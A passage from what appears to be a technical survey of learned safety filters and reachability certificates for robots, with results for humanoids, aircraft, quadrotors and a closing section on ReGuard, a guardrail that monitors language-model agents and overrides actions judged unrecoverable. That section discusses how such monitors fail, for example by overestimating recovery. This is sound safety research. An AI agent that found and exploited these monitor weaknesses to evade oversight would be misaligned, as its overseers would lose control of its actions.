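| Half of the maximum λ | −220.5 | 99.99% | 0.161 | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| Twice the maximum λ | −221.4 | 100% | 0.150 | 17.9 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 0.166 | 9.0 | 98.4% |
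| No data from backup actor | −221.6 | 83.9% | 0.151 | 18.2 | 97.7% |

With a quarter of the maximum penalty, the double integrator left its limits in nearly every run, which explains its higher return. With half the maximum penalty, almost every feasible start was safe, but the average peak violation was 7 per cent above the minimum. As in the braking example, minimising harm took a larger penalty than preventing violations. Doubling the penalty did not reduce safety and lowered the return only slightly.

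Training through the filter mattered most on Car-Circle, where the return fell by more than half without it. It also improved safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without accounting for the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the training data and make a good filter harder to learn.

Searching through 1,025 random actions at each step, instead of using the filter network, was 18 times slower. The search did about as well as the network on the double integrator, but only 96.9 per cent of its Car-Circle runs were safe.

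### A humanoid that falls away from people

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to follow walking commands without entering a protected area that represented a person. The constraint function h was the greatest depth, in metres, to which any part of the robot's body entered the area. The robot began each run at rest outside the area, so it could stay safe by standing still.

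The main baselines were a walking policy with no filter and the same policy with a control barrier function that treats the robot as a point whose velocity can be set directly. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return | Pushed: peak penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
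| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH was safe in 99.95 per cent of runs and kept 97 per cent of the return achieved without a filter. The barrier with a gain of 1 achieved almost the same return but had about 12 unsafe runs, compared with two for FAITH.

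In the second task, a push at the start of each run could make it impossible for the robot to stay both upright and clear of the person. FAITH learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area, although no reward term specified that direction. The reward did penalise contact forces, especially on the head and hands, so the robot learned to protect those parts.

FAITH had the highest safety rate in this task by a small margin, with 596 unsafe runs compared with 634 for the barrier with a gain of 0. Its return was 31 per cent lower than that barrier's. Whether 38 fewer unsafe runs justify the lower return depends on how much it matters to avoid them. FAITH does not weigh safety against return, so a designer who thought the loss of return was too large could not use the task reward to adjust the trade-off.

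The evidence that FAITH limits harm is weaker here than for the double integrator. The penetration figures cover only the starts from which every method failed, because nobody knows which starts were infeasible. FAITH's average penetration was 0.153 metres (with a standard deviation of 0.184 between runs), and the best barrier's average was 0.165 metres.

Zhang and colleagues also ran FAITH on a real G1 robot, with boxes in place of the person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance. After a stronger one, it fell away from the boxes and landed on its legs and torso. They did not collect safety statistics on the real robot. They state that FAITH has no formal guarantee of safety or optimality because the critic uses a discount, λ is finite and learning introduces errors.

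### Harm is whatever h measures

The humanoid minimises the depth of penetration, which may not minimise injury. If it had to either swing a hand 5 centimetres into the protected area at high speed or slowly lean its torso 15 centimetres into it, FAITH would make it swing the hand, although a person would probably prefer the slow lean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out impact severity and human injury. They also define safety as protecting the person, so they don't count a fall as unsafe, which would be badly wrong if the robot were carrying a child.

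With several constraints, the action that minimises the peak violation depends on the units used to measure each violation, and mathematics gives no reason to prefer one choice of units over another. In the earlier example of a car between an obstacle and a lorry, the two violations always added up to at least 3 metres, and the smallest peak came from splitting them equally. If the designer counts each metre of the lorry's overrun as 2, because a lorry does more damage, the car should stop 2 metres past the face of the obstacle instead of 1.5.

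This objection applies equally to slack penalties, rankings and learned relaxation, since they all need some measure of how bad a violation is. A rough measure can still be useful. In the pushed runs where every method failed, the robot with no filter went 25.3 centimetres into the area on average, 10 centimetres further than with FAITH.

But a poor choice of h is hard to notice in testing. Doubling the weight on the lorry changes where the car stops in an unavoidable crash, but leaves the feasible region and the set of safe policies unchanged. Tests that start only from feasible states, as many of the experiments above do, can therefore show whether h ranks violations sensibly only if the controller fails. A designer has to test infeasible starts separately and compare the resulting accidents with what people would consider least harmful.

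## How far can a learned region be trusted?

A learned region can wrongly include a state from which a violation is unavoidable, or wrongly leave out a state that some policy could keep safe. The braking car needs 21 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the learned boundary is at 20 metres, a filter that relies on it may let the car coast to a point where a crash is certain. If the boundary is at 22 metres, the car brakes slightly earlier than it has to and loses some return. Most designers would accept leaving out many safe states to avoid including one unsafe state.

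### Training that errs towards caution

*DeepReach*, a common way to solve Hamilton–Jacobi problems without a grid, trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and penalises deviations equally in both directions. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that *DeepReach*'s values were too optimistic in about a third of states on one aircraft problem and about half on another.

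Givens and colleagues build their own network so that its value can never fall below the current h. Training penalises optimistic errors most heavily and aims for a small cautious error ε in the equation at every state. Further terms penalise needless caution. When they removed these terms, the network called every state unsafe, because nothing else in the training corrected that error. A network whose cautious error was exactly ε at every state would overestimate the safety value by at most ε times the length of the horizon.

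In the aircraft problems, one plane has to avoid another that is chasing it. The two versions describe the same chase, one using three variables and the other six, so a grid solution is available for both. Every flight began in a state that the grid solution marks as safe, and the last column gives the share of flights that ended in a collision.

| Variables | Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Collisions |
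|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.0% |
| 3 | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.4% |
| 6 | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 9.8% |
| 6 | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 7.8% |

With six variables, ConDR missed almost no unsafe states, but one flight in thirteen still ended in a collision. Errors averaged over all states predict accidents poorly because the filter acts only when the plane reaches the boundary, where most errors lie. The evasive manoeuvre also depends on the slope of the learned value, which can be wrong even where the value has the right sign.

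A designer could instead train normally and shift the boundary afterwards. On the three-variable problem, the older methods needed a shift of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions in one set of tests, and they then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR.

Nobody has a reference solution for a quadrotor with 13 variables. When flights started from states that may have been infeasible, 5.2 per cent ended in a collision using ConDR, 8.1 per cent using DeepReach and 8.5 per cent using no filter. The proof that the region is cautious requires an inequality to hold everywhere, but the trained network violated it at about 3 per cent of sampled points. Cautious training therefore makes the dangerous error less common but does not rule it out.

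### Sets that a simulation can check

Another approach lets learning affect the size of the region but not its validity. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* starts from a small *base set* around a resting state, such as a hovering drone, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system in place. A learned backup policy steers towards the base set, and the linear controller takes over on arrival. The *backup-induced set* for a horizon T contains

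the states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within time T without violating the constraint on the way

A controller can check whether a state belongs to this set by simulating the backup policy from that state, much as the rollout-based filter does. The set is controlled invariant for the same reason that a terminal set keeps a planner feasible. A badly trained backup policy makes the set smaller but cannot add an infeasible state to it.

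For the car, the base set can be the stationary cars that have not passed the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, if the backup policy brakes at half strength, the set begins 41 metres from the obstacle, provided the horizon T is at least four seconds. With full braking, it begins at 21 metres, and T need only be two seconds. If T is one second, neither policy can stop the car within the horizon, so the set excludes every car at that speed, even one on an open road.

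In the first test, a vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side of its lane's centre, but the vehicle itself had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. With a learned backup policy instead of a hand-designed one, the set grew from 0.23 to 0.33 on the paper's measure, and the task policy's typical sideways tracking error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. In a separate test with a longer horizon, the learned set covered 98.18 per cent of the region that a grid solver found, measured on a single cross-section at a speed of 5 metres per second.

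The second test used a quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling lower than the top of the loop. The learned backup policy could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. The quadrotor never broke the limit in 10,000 test flights. Nobody has computed the full feasible region for this system, so the share that the learned set leaves out is unknown.

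The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, and the system must start inside the set. The controller checks the backup path only at a finite number of moments, which must be close enough together that it doesn't miss a violation between them.

### A proof that covers every state

A learned value function is quicker to use than a simulation, but someone has to establish that it is valid everywhere. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for a network V and a fixed policy by proving two conditions:

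if V(s) ≤ 0, then h(s) ≤ 0

if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0

Here s′ is the next state under the policy. Together the conditions mean that the states with V(s) ≤ 0 form a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, even if V does not equal the true safety value. Being cautious is not enough, because the earlier set of cars at least 30 metres from the obstacle is cautious but meets only the first condition.

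Each unit of the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear once we fix which units are on. This lets us write the search for a state that breaks a condition as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a problem with linear constraints and some on–off variables. A solver can determine for certain whether such a state exists. If it finds one, we train the network on that state and run the solver again. The region is proved valid once the solver shows that no state breaks a condition.

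Training on counterexamples shrinks the region, and in Yang and colleagues' test on a robot arm with six state variables, it vanished. They therefore also trained the network to add states that meet the constraint and enter the region in one step, which raised the arm's coverage to 40 per cent. The time needed to solve the program is another difficulty, because it typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Although the value network had only 64 hidden units, three of the nine tasks exceeded a two-hour limit until the researchers trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces.

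They eventually verified a region for all nine tasks, which had two to six state variables. The regions covered between 40 and 96 per cent of the states from which the fixed policy stays safe for 100 steps. A better policy might have stayed safe from more states, so the regions could cover a smaller share of the full feasible region.

In one of the tasks, an unverified value network from earlier work classified a robot dog's starting state as safe, but the value rose along the path until the robot violated its constraint. The verified network excluded that starting state from its safe region.

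*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for counterexamples. The earlier method follows gradients to isolated bad states and can miss others far away. The new method uses decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, finds the boxes that probably contain bad states, and draws many training examples from each. The solver still produces the final proof.

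| Task | Variables | Coverage, isolated states | Coverage, boxes | Time, isolated states | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 min | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

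The boxes did not improve coverage for the cart and pole, whose region has a curved boundary that boxes fit badly. The largest task still has only six variables, which is also about the limit for grids. This kind of proof has a practical advantage over a grid because it produces a tiny network that a robot can evaluate almost instantly.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a bound on how far the network deviates from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It uses this bound to derive one set guaranteed to lie inside the true region and another guaranteed to contain it, so the designer can see how much remains uncertain.

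### Disturbances as an opponent

The proofs above take the next state as known. Adding the opponent from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, who chooses a disturbance d, turns the safety Bellman equation into the *Isaacs equation*:

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over d of V(f(s, a, d))}

The opponent sees a before picking d. For the balanced pole, suppose gusts change the lean by up to D at each step:

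x′ = 2x + u + d, with u between −1 and 1 and d between −D and D

Without gusts, the feasible region runs from −1 to 1. With D = 0.25 it shrinks to leans of at most 0.75, and with D = 0.5 to at most 0.5. If D is any larger, no state is safe, because a gust can always push the pole to a lean of D and the controller can hold only leans up to 1 − D, which is less than D. The designer's bound on the disturbance therefore largely determines the feasible region before any learning starts.

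Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the game value as a barrier. They define a safety Q-function that also depends on the disturbance, Q(s, a, d) = max{h(s), V(s′)}, and choose the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

max over d of Q(s, a, d) ≤ (1 − α)V(s)

Inside the feasible region, the safest action always satisfies this. As with the ordinary safety Q-function, the filter needs no equations for the dynamics.

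Training uses a critic, a controller that lowers the critic's value, and a disturbance network that raises it. The disturbance network learns faster, so the controller always faces a nearly worst-case opponent. The disturbance network then trains further against controllers saved from many training runs, because a network trained against a single controller might respond badly to the unusual actions that a filter considers. The filter uses this network's output as the worst disturbance instead of searching for it.

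On a pendulum, the learned region nearly matched the one from a grid solver. The larger test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An opponent could push the robot anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier, in 38 per cent with a filter that switches to the backup policy at the last moment, and in 16 per cent with no filter. The barrier acts earlier, which leaves more room for errors in the critic.

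The opponent in these trials was the same disturbance network that the filter uses to predict the worst case. A different opponent might have found a weakness. The paper proves robustness only against disturbance policies close to the learned one, assuming that the learned one is the worst of them. Fifty successes are also limited evidence, since a robot that fails 5 per cent of trials would still have about an 8 per cent chance of passing 50 in a row.

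*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that adversarial training often becomes unstable when nothing restrains the opponent, because very large disturbances dominate the learning.

### Why probability replaces certainty

Some disturbances have no limit. If the gusts on the pole follow a bell curve, any gust is possible, so no state is safe with certainty and the feasible region is empty. A designer also can't ask for a high probability of staying safe forever if every step carries some risk. A system that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step has a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

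Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore guarantee safety only for a limited time and with a stated probability. A set inside the constraint set is an (N, ε)-*probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still in the set after N steps, the guarantee applies again, but the risk accumulates. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps is at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

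Their method does not require known dynamics. It assumes a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and only the weights are unknown. The chance of staying in a given set is then also a weighted sum of these features, so ordinary regression can estimate it from recorded transitions. The method works backwards from the last step and subtracts from each estimate a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It deletes the states whose estimate is then below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until no more states are deleted, much like the original deletion method.

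The result involves a second probability, the confidence η, which accounts for the chance that the data are unrepresentative, while ε accounts for chance events as the system runs. If the designer fixes a set in advance, the surviving states meet the requirement with probability at least η. This guarantee does not automatically apply to the set the search ends with, because the search may favour a set that looks better on the data than it is. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one batch of data to find a set and a fresh, independent batch to certify it.

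They describe the linear model as a compromise that makes the calculation tractable, and do not claim that real machines behave this way. For continuous states, they also round each state to a lattice point, which brings back the rapid growth that limits grids. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) met a similar limit in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, which covers systems with both random noise and an opponent. They completed a certificate for a game with one state variable, but their experiments with three, four and ten variables produced only candidate solutions.

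### What no certificate covers

Every certificate depends on a model. If worn brakes lose a tenth of their force, the car needs 23.2 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a car at the certified boundary of 21 metres overshoots by 2.2 metres. For the tasks with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues verified a neural network that approximates the dynamics, and they acknowledge the mismatch with a real robot. The guarantee for Clement and colleagues' filter also assumes that the learned model of the backup policy's behaviour is exact inside the region.

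A margin helps if the designer knows roughly how wrong the model is. Givens and colleagues made the chasing plane faster than the model assumed and the fleeing plane slower by the same fraction. Collisions stayed at their original rate until that fraction roughly reached the training margin ε, and then increased. But a larger margin made the region less accurate.

Clement and colleagues tested their verified region on a model racing car in a detailed simulator, with a steering delay and errors in the sensed corridor. The task controller collided in all five runs, the backup policy alone in four, and the filter that combined them in none. The researchers had verified the backup policy, so its four collisions must have happened outside the conditions of the proof, which include a start inside the region and a corridor of constant width. The filter also braked when the car was predicted to leave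 the region, and the proof does not cover braking. The filter then steered a real model car around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

A certificate also proves safety only with respect to h, so verification cannot reveal a constraint that h omits. In the quadrotor test from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the only constraint was the ceiling, so a drone that recovered by diving through the floor would have counted as safe.

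Finally, the controller acts on a measured state, which may be wrong. Suppose the car's sensors can be off by up to 1 metre and 1 metre per second. At a reading of 20 metres per second, the car could be travelling at 21, which requires 23.1 metres to stop, and the obstacle could be a metre closer than it appears. The car must therefore start to brake when the measured distance is 24.1 metres instead of 21. This calculation requires a bound on the sensor error, which is hard to obtain when a neural network estimates the state from camera images. *GUARDIAN* (2026) considers perception networks that an attacker may be trying to fool. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and verification tools that bound a network's output over a whole box of possible inputs.

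### Guardrails for language-model agents

Researchers have also applied safety value functions to *language-model agents*, in which a text-generating model chooses actions such as clicking on a web page or steering a car. Most guardrails for these agents classify proposed outputs and block those that look unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when a car is speeding toward an obstacle.

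Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained on the discounted safety equation. Its state is the text the agent has seen and produced, and its actions are pieces of text. The constraint function is based on the simulated outcome instead of the wording. In driving, it depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in shopping, on how far the cart exceeds the budget. ReGuard estimates whether recovery is still possible after the agent's proposed action. If not, it replaces the action with its own.

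We can work out the feasible region of the shopping task by hand. The cart's total must be under 50 dollars before checkout, and the agent can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds six items at 16 dollars and three at 10, for a total of 126. Removing five of the 16-dollar items leaves 46 dollars, so the cart is feasible. If the agent first removes a 10-dollar item, the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining removals is 52 dollars, so it can no longer avoid violating the limit.

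ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also met it from seven without special training. The difference was clearer in the driving task. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal safely when it drove by itself.

| Driving policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
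| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The third policy learned from another model's predictions of whether each action would keep the car safe. When the researchers replaced those predictions with correct labels, the policy's success rate rose to 81.9 per cent, so the unreliable predictions were the main problem. The untrained models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might do much better.

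ReGuard mostly erred by classifying unsafe actions as safe. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the actions after which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but only 56 per cent of those after which the policy could not. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. The discount in the training equation also biases the model towards overestimation, though they did not test whether it caused these errors.

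The same guardrail improved the success of three driving agents of different sizes without retraining. A monitor that looked only one step ahead did not improve their success, even when paired with a good recovery policy, because it warned too late. In another test, ReGuard gave written advice to a language model that played a human driver. When ReGuard gave advice only when needed, the success rate rose from 45 to 64 per cent for one simulated driver and from 26 to 42 per cent for another that listened only to urgent warnings. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so this mainly tested whether its advice persuaded the driver.

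Some of the theory carries over to text. A largest safe set still exists if the state contains everything that affects the future. A transcript may leave some of this out, since two different situations can produce the same words. Pandya and colleagues treat each text as a single state of the world and note that a stricter treatment would have to consider every state the text could describe.

Their equation also averages over chance outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a safety value of −3 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is −1, so the action counts as safe even though half the runs end in a violation. The value function therefore no longer guarantees safety in every run, even if the network learns it perfectly.

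The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many areas. Whether advice has misled someone is hard to measure, unlike a cart total, and using a learned judgement in place of h would add its own errors.

Formal verification is far from feasible at this scale, because the methods above handle at most six state variables and the driving agent's text enters the network as about 379,000 numbers. Backup-induced sets may be easier to transfer when the task is simple. In the shop, removing the most expensive items first is a backup policy, and a few lines of code can check before every action whether this policy could still meet the budget afterwards. The check uses only the prices and the number of removals left, so its guarantee would not depend on the language model.
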